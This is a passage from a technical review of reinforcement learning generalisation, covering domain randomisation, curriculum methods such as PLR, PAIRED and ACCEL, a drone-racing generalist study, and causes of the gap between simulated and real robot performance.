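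This strictness limits how much the systems can differ. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026) assumes that at least one controller stabilises all the systems in the range. Such a controller may not exist. Suppose that two systems differ only in that one has its motor wired backwards, so the state follows x_next = 1.5x + u in the first and x_next = 1.5x − u in the second. The first is stable only if K is between −2.5 and −0.5, and the second only if K is between 0.5 and 2.5. No fixed K works for both, but a policy with memory could test the motor's direction and then choose K to match.

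When a shared controller does exist, Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie's algorithm starts from one and lowers the average cost with each step, keeping the steps small enough that every sampled system stays stable. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) proves that policy gradient methods, which include PPO, reach the best average controller if the systems are similar enough. Both results concern how well training solves the randomised problem, and neither guarantees good performance in a system outside the range.

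### How wide the ranges should be

A range that is too narrow may miss the real environment, while one that is too wide forces the policy to compromise over contexts it will never meet. *Physics Filtering Favors the Generalization of Robot Learning* (2026) describes the average objective as sacrificing accuracy for robustness. Fujinami and colleagues' analysis shows how the cost of width grows in linear systems. For a distribution centred on the estimate, their bound on the excess cost includes this term:

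2 × tr(V × H)

V is the variance of the randomised parameters, and H (not the episode length above) measures how sensitive the controller's cost is to errors in them. The trace, tr, sums the parameters' contributions. Variance grows with the square of a range's width, so doubling every range quadruples this term. If the ranges stay fixed, more data does not remove it. Fujinami and colleagues therefore narrow the ranges as data accumulate. Their proof covers only fairly small ranges, but it supports the practical advice to randomise most where measurements are least certain.

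Xu and Tran instead start with narrow parameter ranges and widen them steadily over a fixed number of episodes. This makes early learning easier but leaves open how wide the final ranges should be. Other methods choose training contexts according to the policy's progress.

Designers can also use data from the real system to set the ranges. In offline domain randomisation, they fit a distribution of simulator parameters to recorded transitions, then train the agent on simulators drawn from it. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) proved in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* that the fitted distribution narrows to the true parameters as the amount of recorded data grows. With unlimited data, the method would therefore find the system's parameters exactly and no longer randomise them.

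Their proof assumes that the recordings contain enough information to distinguish the true parameters from all others. A recording of a cart that nobody pushes, for example, reveals nothing about its mass. In such cases, the estimate converges to a set of parameter values that fit the recordings equally well. A policy may need to handle all of them, because environments with these different values can behave differently in situations the recordings don't cover.

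### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the real system. For instance, if a real cart has a wheel that sometimes sticks and the simulator has no such effect, varying the mass can't reproduce the sticking. Chen and colleagues' bounds don't apply when the simulator is misspecified. Fickinger and colleagues show that their method still converges to the parameters that best explain the recordings, but those parameters don't necessarily produce the best policy.

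Fujinami and colleagues suggest that robustness to this kind of error is a key reason domain randomisation succeeds in robotics, but they leave the theory to future work. Zhao and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect support, showing that varying one part of the environment can protect against a disturbance left out of training. Policies trained with varied dynamics but no added observation noise coped better with that noise in all five tasks. For the half-cheetah, the score rose from 1,030 to 1,630.

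Training with observation noise didn't consistently help under changed dynamics. It nearly doubled the half-cheetah's score, from 1,871 to 3,589, but cut the double pendulum's from 7,014 to 1,179, apparently because the noise prevented the policy from learning the task at all. These tests used the same simulator for training and testing, so they can't measure the effect of physics that the simulator lacks. Measuring that effect requires a different simulator or a physical robot.

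## How should training environments be chosen, and does generality cost performance?

Domain randomisation draws environments from the same ranges throughout training, however much the policy has learned. Choosing environments according to the policy's progress often gives better results in unseen environments, provided the chosen ones still resemble the test environments. The resulting policy tends to do somewhat worse in any one environment than a specialist trained only there. In a drone-racing study from June 2026, a single policy took 9% to 37% longer per lap than specialists on four tracks it had not seen in training, but the specialists could not fly other tracks.

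### Trivial and impossible environments

A policy learns little from environments it has mastered or from ones where it always fails, because every episode ends the same way. Uniform sampling can produce many of both. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem of environments that are too easy with a grid world in which the designer leaves the positions of the agent, goal and obstacles unspecified. Randomly placed blocks rarely form walls, so the agent gets hardly any practice at navigating mazes.

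The opposite problem arises in BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot crosses rough terrain. Many random terrains are too difficult to learn from, and a policy may learn to avoid falling over rather than to walk.

One remedy is to train on the environments where the policy does worst, as EPOpt does within each batch. But if an algorithm is free to design the environments, the worst one is usually impossible to solve. Dennis and colleagues tested an adversary that earned reward whenever the agent did badly, and it built mazes with unreachable goals.

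### Prioritised level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, left the level generator alone and changed only how often the agent returns to each level. After every episode, their method (PLR) scores the level by the size of the errors in the value function's predictions:

score = average over the episode of |advantage estimate|

When rewards are rare, a level the agent always fails has a return of zero, which the value function soon learns to predict. Returns on mastered levels are just as predictable, so the value function's errors should be largest on levels the agent completes only some of the time.

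PLR ranks the levels it has seen by score and, for 90% of replays, picks each level with a probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the value used on Procgen, the second-ranked level has 1/1,024 of the weight of the first, so one level gets nearly all of these replays until its score falls. The other 10% of replays favour levels the agent has not played for a long time, whose scores are out of date. The agent's performance improved only when PLR used both rules. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still samples levels with this combination.

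On new levels under Procgen's easy protocol, with ten runs per game, PLR averaged 128.3% of the return of uniform sampling. DrAC with automatically chosen augmentation averaged 129.8%, and the two together reached 176.4%. PLR's improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. It raised the return from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but left it at 5.5 in Maze. Returns on the training levels also rose, so part of the benefit came from learning the games better.

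On a grid-world task with obstructed mazes, PLR with 6,000 training levels did better on new levels than uniform sampling from all roughly 4 billion possible levels. It moved from easier to harder levels without any information about their difficulty.

In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for PLR's effect on generalisation. They trained a simple classifier to identify, from the policy network's internal features, which of 200 Procgen levels the agent was playing. It was right 49% of the time after training with uniform sampling and 35% after training with PLR, compared with 0.5% for guessing. To predict returns perfectly, a network usually has to recognise the individual level. PLR avoids levels with small prediction errors, so it limits further training on levels the network has begun to memorise.

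Garcin and colleagues also selected levels directly by how hard they were to identify. This cut the classifier's accuracy to 19% and gave the smallest generalisation gap of the strategies they compared, but also the lowest test scores.

### Regret and PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues avoid impossible levels by choosing levels for their regret:

regret = best possible return on the level − the policy's return on it

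Suppose that reaching the goal earns up to 1, less a deduction for the time taken.

| Level | Best possible return | Policy's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Winding maze | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimises the policy's return picks a maze whose goal is walled off, while one that maximises regret picks a winding maze where the policy has the most room to improve.

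The best possible return is rarely known, so their method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. An adversary network builds a level by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time. The policy being trained (the protagonist) and the antagonist each play the level several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. In the winding maze, for example, the estimate would be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 if the antagonist's best return was 0.7. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for high regret and the protagonist for low regret.

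Because faster solutions earn more reward, the highest regret tends to come from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to build a harder one. Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play their best response, the protagonist's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret. However, training isn't guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

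The policies were tested on hand-designed layouts, with five training seeds and ten attempts per seed. Policies trained with PAIRED solved 40% of attempts in Labyrinth and 18% in Maze. Those trained against the adversary that minimised return solved 10% and 0%, and those trained on random levels solved none in either layout. All the methods did well in simpler layouts, such as four connected rooms, so PAIRED's advantage appeared only when the route to the goal was long.

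### Editing levels with ACCEL

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes PAIRED as able to create levels but slow to adapt, while PLR adapts quickly but is limited to levels it has already encountered. The paper modifies PLR so that the agent learns only from replayed levels, not from the random levels it plays to score them. This gives PLR a guarantee at equilibrium like PAIRED's. Still, random search is unlikely to find a complicated, well-structured level among a huge number of possible levels.

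In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduce ACCEL, which makes small random edits to levels with high estimated regret, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. The agent plays each edited level without learning from it, and the level joins the training collection only if its estimated regret is high. Starting from empty rooms, this process gradually produces elaborate mazes. The method is based on the assumption that a small edit usually changes the regret only a little, so levels similar to a useful one are worth trying.

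ACCEL policies succeeded in 53% of attempts in mazes of 51 × 51 cells, much larger than any they had trained on. PLR policies succeeded in 25%, and the other methods failed. In BipedalWalker, ACCEL completed 65% of episodes on a standard difficult course, compared with 21% for PLR. On stairs, which neither method had included in training, ACCEL completed 12% and PLR 2%. Starting with easy terrain contributed more to the BipedalWalker results than editing did.

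### Problems with estimating regret

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from errors in the value function. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (*No Regrets*, 2024) checked two common estimates in a simulated robot-navigation task and found that both tracked the policy's success rate instead of its regret. Policies therefore spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. In a version of the task with several robots, none of the existing methods beat training on random levels.

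The idea of regret itself held up. When the researchers restricted training to solvable levels and scored each by its failure rate, which comes close to true regret, the policies did well. Their practical alternative is learnability. If the policy completes a level with probability p, then:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

A level's learnability is 0.25 if the policy completes it half the time, 0.09 if it completes it 90% of the time, and 0 if it always or never completes it. The method tries the policy on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest learnability, and trains on an equal mix of these and new random levels.

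Rutherford and colleagues then sampled 10,000 solvable levels and scored each policy on the ones where it did worst. Learnability did better than random levels, PLR and ACCEL by this measure. The methods performed about equally well on average across all 10,000 levels of the single-robot task, so a test that reports only the average could have missed the benefit. The formula requires outcomes that are either success or failure, and the extra trial episodes are practical only in a fast simulator. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps regret as the goal and proposes a better estimate of it, which improved every environment-design method tested.

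### Drift away from the target environments

Any method that favours some levels over others changes the training distribution, and the test distribution doesn't change with it. PLR failed to beat uniform sampling in three Procgen games, including miner. As the number of training levels in miner grew, PLR's generalisation gap shrank because scores on the training levels fell, while test scores did not improve. The policy still did well on the mix of levels that PLR chose. Garcin and colleagues measure this effect with a second gap:

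shift gap = average return on the mix of levels used in training − average return on the original training levels, equally weighted

Generating new levels can cause more drift, because a solvable level may belong to a different task. Garcin and colleagues showed this in a grid world where the agent sees only adjacent cells. Green "moss" is more common near the goal and orange "lava" farther away, so the agent should search near moss. A level with the pattern reversed is still solvable, but training on it rewards the agent for searching near lava.

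They gave each method 512 levels that followed the pattern, or a simulator that could produce any level, and tested the policies on 2,048 new levels that followed the same pattern. Random generation, PLR with random generation and ACCEL had small generalisation gaps but low test scores. Their policies did poorly even on the 512 original levels.

DRED generates levels that resemble the originals. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses levels into a short code and reconstructs them. It then creates new levels by blending the codes of two originals. The share of generated levels grows during training. On the new levels, DRED's return was 1.2 times that of the next best method. On levels nine times larger, it solved three times as many.

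Replacing the autoencoder with ACCEL's random edits, but still introducing the edited levels gradually, gave the second-best scores. Without the gradual introduction, these levels made the policy much worse, so unsuitable levels seem to be most harmful early in training.

Garcin and colleagues designed this grid world to expose drift, and the effect may be smaller elsewhere. In most tests of ACCEL and similar methods, any solvable level counts as part of the target. DRED also requires a representative set of starting levels, which a designer may not have.

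### Training one policy for many drone tracks

In drone racing, a policy has to fly through a sequence of gates as fast as possible. Tracks that people would build are a small fraction of the possible gate arrangements, so wasted training and drift are both concerns.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Environment as Policy*, trained a racing policy and a second network that moved the gates of 100 simulated tracks, which all began as the same oval. The second network earned the most reward for tracks that were harder than half of the current set but easier than the hardest tenth. The racing policy completed all six unseen test tracks, while a policy trained with randomly moved gates completed only two.

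*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, by Green, Xing and colleagues, tested generalisation on 40 tracks instead of six. They trained the policy with PPO in 96 parallel simulated environments for 500 million steps. The policy observes the drone's motion, its own previous action and the positions of the next two gates, but not the rest of the track.

The tracks run in parallel because training on one after another causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. When Green and colleagues trained a policy on four tracks in sequence, it mastered each one, but its success on earlier tracks dropped to zero after every switch.

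To generate a track, the algorithm picks random points in the available space, keeping a minimum distance between them, and fits a smooth closed curve to them. It places gates at equal distances along the curve, facing in the direction of travel, and starts again if any gates are too close together or too near the boundary. The curve guarantees a smooth route through all the gates, and limits on spacing and curvature make it more likely, but not certain, that a drone can fly the route at speed.

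The algorithm replaces a track when the policy's return on it levels off. For each track, it calculates the rank correlation ρ between time and return over the last 600 rounds of training. A steady rise gives a ρ close to 1, and a flat curve gives a ρ close to 0. The probability of replacing the track in a given round is:

p = 1 / (1 + 1000ρ²)

This is 1 when ρ is 0, about 9% when ρ is 0.1 and 0.4% when ρ is 0.5. The rule doesn't require the best possible return, which would take a lot of computation to find for every track. It also discards both mastered and hopeless tracks, since the return is flat on both.

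### Results on unseen tracks

The study's score is the average of success times performance over the test tracks. Performance is 1 divided by the fastest lap time in seconds, so a 5-second lap scores 0.2. A policy that flies 5-second laps on half the tracks and crashes on the rest scores 0.1, the same as one that completes every track in 10 seconds. The second policy is better for a drone that a crash could destroy, so the success rate should also be considered separately.

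| Policy | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 69.8% | 0.1652 |
| Generalist flying from camera images | 60.8% | 0.0522 |
| Environment as Policy | 2.4% | 0.0222 |
| Single-track specialists | 0.0% | 0.0003 |

The generalist succeeds 29 times as often as Environment as Policy, but its score is 7.4 times as high. If both of the older method's figures came from the same flights, its successful laps would have averaged about 1.1 seconds, which is implausibly fast. The study must have measured or averaged success and score differently, so the improvement is clearly large but its exact size is uncertain.

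The test also favoured the new method, because 31 of the 40 tracks came from the same generator as its training tracks. People designed the other nine. This probably explains part of the older method's drop from 100% on six tracks to 2.4% on 40, but the drop also suggests that six tracks were too few to establish general skill.

### Which parts of the method helped

Green and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time. They tested track replacement without L2 regularisation, so those scores can be compared only with each other.

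| Version | L2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | 0.165 |
| Recurrent network | Yes | 0.143 |
| Gates placed uniformly at random | Yes | 0.081 |
| Tracks replaced when learning levels off | No | 0.111 |
| Same tracks throughout | No | 0.100 |
| Tracks replaced at random times | No | 0.097 |

Generating feasible tracks had the largest effect, doubling the score. Most of the test tracks came from the same generator, so the policy benefited both from wasting less training on impossible tracks and from training on tracks more like the test tracks. Scores for the nine human-designed tracks alone would help to separate these two benefits.

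Replacing tracks when learning levelled off raised the score by about 10%, and using a different statistical test to detect the levelling off gave almost the same result. Replacing tracks at random times lowered the score by 3%, which is small enough to be chance. Fresh tracks therefore seem to help only if the policy has had time to learn from the old ones.

The recurrent network scored 13% lower than the ordinary one, mainly because it crashed more often. Memory probably added little because the policy already observes the drone's motion and the next two gates, and the drone's physics are the same on every track.

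### Evidence that specialists memorise a route

Two demonstrations help explain why the specialists failed elsewhere. In the first, Green and colleagues added a gate to a figure-of-eight track, on the path that a policy trained on that track already flew. The policy could have continued exactly as before, but after clearing the new gate it became unstable and crashed. In the second, a policy trained on the BigS track flew the Kidney track and turned the wrong way at the first gate, in the direction that BigS required.

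The likely explanation is that the network has learned what to do for the observations that occur along one route, and that the extra gate changed those observations. The network has no memory, so it can't be replaying a stored list of commands. The value functions also fit this explanation. Around the first gate of one track, the specialist's value function was high only in a single narrow corridor, while the generalist's was high across a broad region leading through the gate. These are individual examples, not success rates over many trials, but they are consistent with the specialists' near-total failure on the 40 test tracks.

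### The cost in lap time

The study compared simulated lap times on four human-designed tracks. Each specialist was tested on the track it had trained on, but the generalist had not trained on any of the four.

| Track | Specialist, seconds | Generalist, seconds | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 15% |
| BigS | 4.10 | 4.51 | 10% |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 37% |
| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | 9% |

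The generalist's laps took 18% longer on average than the specialists'. The paper describes it as 14.5% slower, which is the difference as a share of the generalist's own lap time. Training for more than 500 million steps did not significantly improve generalisation. The generalist may still be slower because it sees only two gates ahead, while a specialist can learn to position itself for turns it can't yet see.

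The measured performance loss from generality depends on how good the specialists are. In Environment as Policy (Wang et al., 2024), the generalist completed BigS in 7.5 seconds and the specialist took 9.2, which suggests that the specialist was poorly trained. The 2026 specialist took only 4.1 seconds. The 2026 generalist's lap times are 38% shorter than the 2024 generalist's, but specialists also became at least 40% faster between the two studies, so much of the improvement probably comes from changes to the drone or the training setup.

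The generalist also appears fast compared with controllers that don't use reinforcement learning. With the same drone parameters, it completed SplitS in 5.42 seconds. Two model-based controllers, which repeatedly optimise the path ahead and need tuning for each track, took 5.67 and 5.38 seconds.

Other drone studies report small losses in performance from generality. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) trained one policy to race against an opponent on four varied tracks. On unseen tracks, it did only marginally worse than track-specific policies. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained a single controller for different quadcopters, and it flew slightly slower than controllers trained for each one. Wider randomisation made policies more robust but slower.

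Generality may reduce performance more on very difficult tasks. POET, an earlier method for BipedalWalker, trains a separate specialist for each of its hardest terrains. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL's generalists on six terrain settings that POET's specialists had solved, and the generalists had low success rates. The comparison was not quite fair, because each specialist had faced one fixed terrain, while the generalists faced a new terrain with the same settings in every episode.

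### Fine-tuning the generalist

The generalist is a useful starting point for a drone that will fly only one track. Green and colleagues trained it on a single track for up to 100 million more steps, with a lower learning rate. On average, it needed 23% of the iterations needed by a specialist trained from scratch, and its lap times were as good or better. This is adaptation rather than zero-shot generalisation, but it shows that broad training did not prevent the network from becoming fast on one track.

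The 23% figure excludes the 500 million steps of general training, so there is a net saving only when policies are needed for many tracks. Fine-tuning may also destroy the ability to fly other tracks, as happened in the experiment on catastrophic forgetting.

### Unfamiliar kinds of track

All the test tracks had six to eight gates, and most came from the training generator, so the study mainly measures generalisation to new samples from the training distribution. Green and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how well the policy performs on other families of tracks, or with moving gates or new obstacles.

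Wang and colleagues tested their policy on a figure-of-eight track where two gates slid back and forth by up to 2 metres. It completed every attempt when the gates moved at 0.6 metres per second, but only 31% at 0.75.

A policy that handles one kind of variation may not handle another. The policy in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) avoids obstacles in new positions and tolerates small shifts of the gates, but fails on new track layouts.

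## Why do policies trained in simulation do worse on real hardware?

Every simulator gets some details of the physical world wrong, and a policy trained in it can come to depend on those details. Simulators often misrepresent contact physics, motor response, camera images and the robot's estimate of its own position. Training can make the problem worse, because it reinforces whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of an error.

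The drop in performance varies widely between tasks. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune policies for a two-armed robot. The success rate for stacking bowls was 60% in varied simulated tests and 59% on the real robot, but the rate for hitting a block with a hammer fell from 52% to 10%.

### Why robots train in simulation

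Deep reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience, and a physical system can't produce it faster than real time. Researchers commonly train Atari agents for 200 million frames, which would take more than 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026, *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*). On real hardware, a failed attempt may also damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue without help (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026, *Physical AI*). A modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor, with no risk of physical damage from a crash.

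*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the difference in how well a policy does in them. A policy can transfer well despite a large reality gap if its actions don't depend on the details the simulator gets wrong.

### Contact and friction

When two objects touch, their surfaces deform, and the friction between them depends on how fast they slide. Simulators usually model contact at only a few points and use a simplified friction rule, which is much faster to compute. The rule also needs a friction coefficient, which is hard to measure and can change over time.

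Suppose a gripper with two fingers has to lift a 0.5 kg object, which weighs about 4.9 newtons. If μ is the friction coefficient, each finger must press with a force of at least:

force = 4.9 / (2μ)

If the friction coefficient is 0.6 in the simulator, a grip force of 4.1 newtons is enough to hold the object, and a policy penalised for wasted effort might learn to press with 4.5. If the real coefficient is 0.4, holding the object takes 6.1 newtons, so it slips out of the gripper.

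### Motors and delays

Most simulated motors produce the commanded force immediately. Real motors take time to respond, and gears add play and further delay. A manufacturer's controller usually sits between the policy and the motor, often with filters and safety limits that the simulator leaves out. Battery voltage also drops under load, which reduces the force available.

A drone flying at 10 metres per second might learn in simulation to turn as late as it can while still getting through a gate. If the real motors respond 30 milliseconds later than the simulated ones, the drone travels another 30 centimetres before it turns, and may hit the frame. Delay also makes later corrections less accurate, because each one responds to a position the drone has already left.

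### Sensors and images

Simulated depth cameras typically measure the distance to every surface cleanly. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, real ones lose data around the edges of objects, and their errors vary with distance and surface. If a shiny mug leaves a hole in the depth image, a policy that has never encountered such holes may treat the space as empty and drive the gripper into the mug. Real colour images have other faults, such as lens flare and distortion during fast motion.

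Zhou and colleagues tested sensing and action together by having an agent trained in simulation play a video game on a separate computer through a camera and an electronically controlled keyboard. They report a drop of 1,160% relative to human-level performance. The drop can exceed 100% presumably because the agent played far better in simulation than people do. An agent trained directly on the physical equipment reached about 49% of human-level performance after 10 million steps, so the game was still playable through that equipment.

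### State estimation

A simulator can give a policy the robot's exact position, but a real robot has to estimate it. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured the error in this estimate on a small wheeled robot that had to stop within 20 cm of a goal. Estimates from the robot's wheels and motion sensors were wrong by about 40 cm on average, so the robot could avoid every obstacle, stop where it calculated the goal to be, and still fail. Adding a laser scanner cut the error to about 7 cm.

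A failed action doesn't necessarily show which component caused the failure. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, and telling these apart requires measurements from each part of the system.

### How training exploits a simulator's errors

Some simulator errors make a policy look better than it is, and others make it look worse. Training searches for the highest score, so it tends to select policies that benefit from the errors.

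Suppose ten policies would each earn a return of 50 on the real robot, but the simulator adds or subtracts 10 at random for each policy. The simulator is right on average, but the best simulated return will almost certainly be 60. If an eleventh, more cautious policy earned 55 both in simulation and on the robot, training would then select a policy that earns 60 in simulation but only 50 on the robot.

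Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. They consider a policy optimised on n simulators with randomly drawn parameters, and show that:

expected value of the best average return on the n simulators ≥ best expected return over all possible parameters

The expected value on the left can't increase as n grows, so training on more simulators tends to reduce the bias. The result assumes that the real environment comes from the same distribution as the simulators. Physics that every simulator gets wrong can therefore add to the overestimation.

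Simulator errors also affect some behaviours more than others. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes methods based on the hypothesis that simulators are accurate for static gaits but inaccurate for highly dynamic ones. If so, a fast gait with an excellent simulated score may be a worse choice for the real robot than a slow gait with a good score.

Kadian and colleagues found that policies trained in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation, exploited the way it handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along the wall instead of stopping, and the policies used this to get around obstacles. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through the wall, so some routes were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible path. The real robot stops when it touches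 a wall, so these policies failed badly on it.

### Ways to measure the gap

The simplest measure of the drop in performance is the change in success rate from simulation to hardware, in percentage points. Success rate doesn't show how well the robot completed the task, so researchers also compare return, lap time or path length. Comparing returns requires the same reward in both environments, which can be difficult if the simulated reward uses information that no real sensor provides, such as the exact moment of a collision.

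When choosing between policies, their order matters more than the size of the drop. Kadian and colleagues measured agreement by the Pearson correlation between policies' simulated and real scores. This correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if simulated scores don't help predict real ones. Spearman's correlation uses only the rankings, so it treats a swap between two nearly equal policies like a swap between a good policy and a bad one. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation, which takes the size of the mistake into account.

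| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 65% |
| C | 60% | 20% |

In this invented example, the simulator ranks only A and B in the wrong order, and their real scores differ by 5 points. The measure finds each policy's largest real difference in any wrongly ordered pair (5, 5 and 0 here) and averages them to get 3.3 points. Success drops by 28 points on average between simulation and hardware, but the policy that does best in simulation is only 5 points behind the best policy on hardware.

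In *DREAM* (2026), success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower in a reconstructed simulation than on the real robot, with one exception, but the comparison between policies came out the same in both.

### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

Kadian and colleagues scanned a room to build a simulated copy, then ran nine policies over the same routes in both. The policies were trained with a version of PPO and differed in their sensors and training conditions. Each policy attempted five routes three times in each of three obstacle layouts, for a total of 405 simulated and 405 real runs.

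Under the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. A score that multiplies success by path efficiency had a higher correlation, 0.60, but the simulator still ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order. The table shows this score for four of the policies.

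| Policy's sensor and training | Real | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, strong motion noise, no sliding | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth, moderate motion noise, no sliding | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Colour, strong motion noise, no sliding | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour, no motion noise, sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

With sliding on, the third policy appeared better than the second, although it was much worse on the real robot. Turning sliding off in the test corrected the order, raised the correlation across all nine policies to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the path score, and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs to five.

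The researchers chose these settings from 22 combinations by comparing each one with the same real runs, so the correlation may be lower for new policies or another room. The best combination had no motion noise, although real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest their noise model may not have matched the real robot.

How closely simulated results match real ones also depends on the task. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success on general manipulation tasks, but 0.74 across all its tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The simulators' average rank correlations with real results were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. One simulator ranked the models in the same order as the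 real tests when the wording of the instructions changed, but had a correlation of zero when the scene's appearance changed. With only five models, a few changes in the ranking can alter these figures considerably.

### Whether more realistic simulation helps

More detailed simulated physics can make a policy worse. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer four-legged robots through buildings. Each policy chose a direction and speed once per second. A detailed simulation calculated the leg forces and contacts 240 times per second, while a simple one moved the robot straight to where that direction and speed would take it.

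On a real Spot robot, policies trained in the simple simulation completed all their runs. Policies trained in two detailed simulators completed 40% and about two thirds of their runs, over 15 runs each. In a separate simulated comparison, the simple version was fast enough to provide ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. Policies trained in the detailed simulators also overfitted to those simulators' physics. For one robot, success fell from 50% to 22% when policies were tested in the other detailed simulator instead of the one they were trained in.

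Spot's built-in controller moves the legs, so the policy didn't need to learn the physics that the simple simulation left out. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that low-level walking and dexterous manipulation require detailed physics. Standard simulators have difficulty modelling ropes. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), results from a baseline built on one such simulator had a correlation of only 0.24 with real success at routing a rope.

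Jin and colleagues ran over 10,000 real-world trials and found that more realistic simulation did help in manipulation. More realistic images consistently raised success on real robots, though going beyond a medium setting added little. Realistic gravity, friction and bounce also helped, but less. These policies learned from simulated demonstrations, so slower simulation didn't reduce their training experience as it did in Truong and colleagues' study. Extra detail therefore seems worthwhile when the policy's own decisions depend on it and the simulator stays fast enough for training.

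### The 2026 drone flights

*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* tested its generalist racing policy on a real drone. The policy completed all four tracks, flying six laps on each.

| Track | Simulated lap, seconds | Real lap, seconds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.940 | 3.273 | 11.3% |
| BigS | 4.514 | 4.633 | 2.6% |
| Kidney | 3.202 | 3.511 | 9.7% |
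| SplitS | 5.140 | 5.278 | 2.7% |

The gap is the extra time a real lap takes, as a share of the simulated lap time. For Figure8, it is (3.273 − 2.940) / 2.940 = 11.3%, and the mean over the four tracks is 6.6%. The real drone was about 0.3 seconds slower on each of the two shortest laps and just over 0.1 seconds slower on the others. Simulated laps on Figure8 varied by about 0.44 seconds, more than the difference between simulated and real laps, so the exact gap on that track is uncertain.

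The policy had not trained on any of these layouts, so the real flights tested it on new tracks and new hardware at once. The gap between simulated and real lap times still isolates the effect of the hardware, because both laps use the same policy and layout, and the simulated lap already includes any time lost to the unfamiliar layout.

Four tracks are too few to establish a success rate. If the outcomes were independent, the policy would complete all four about 24% of the time even at its simulated success rate of 69.8% on unseen tracks. The four were also well-known, human-designed tracks rather than a random sample, and repeated laps on them provide little evidence of how the policy would perform on other layouts.

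The flights also avoided some sources of error, because an external motion-capture system measured the drone's position and a workstation ran the policy and transmitted its commands. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the policy would fly with onboard cameras and position estimates. The study reports real lap times only for the generalist, so it doesn't show whether the simulator ranks racing policies correctly.

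## What narrows the gap between simulation and hardware?

Varying the simulator's physics during training has the clearest support from tests on real robots. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. The arm succeeded in 8 of 12 real attempts after training with varied physics and in none of 10 after training with fixed physics. Fitting the simulator to measurements may work better where the simulator represents the right physics, but the main comparison of the two methods took place in simulation. Policies that infer the context while acting can do better than those that don't, though they may fail in conditions unlike any in training. Learning on the robot can correct errors that the simulator's designers did not anticipate, but it needs real experience and usually a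 person to reset the robot.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish between making the simulator more like the real world, as system identification does, and making the policy robust to the differences that remain. They recommend doing both, then testing on the robot, adjusting the simulator and retraining.

| Strategy | What it adjusts | Real data needed | If reality lies outside the modelled range |
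|---|---|---|---|
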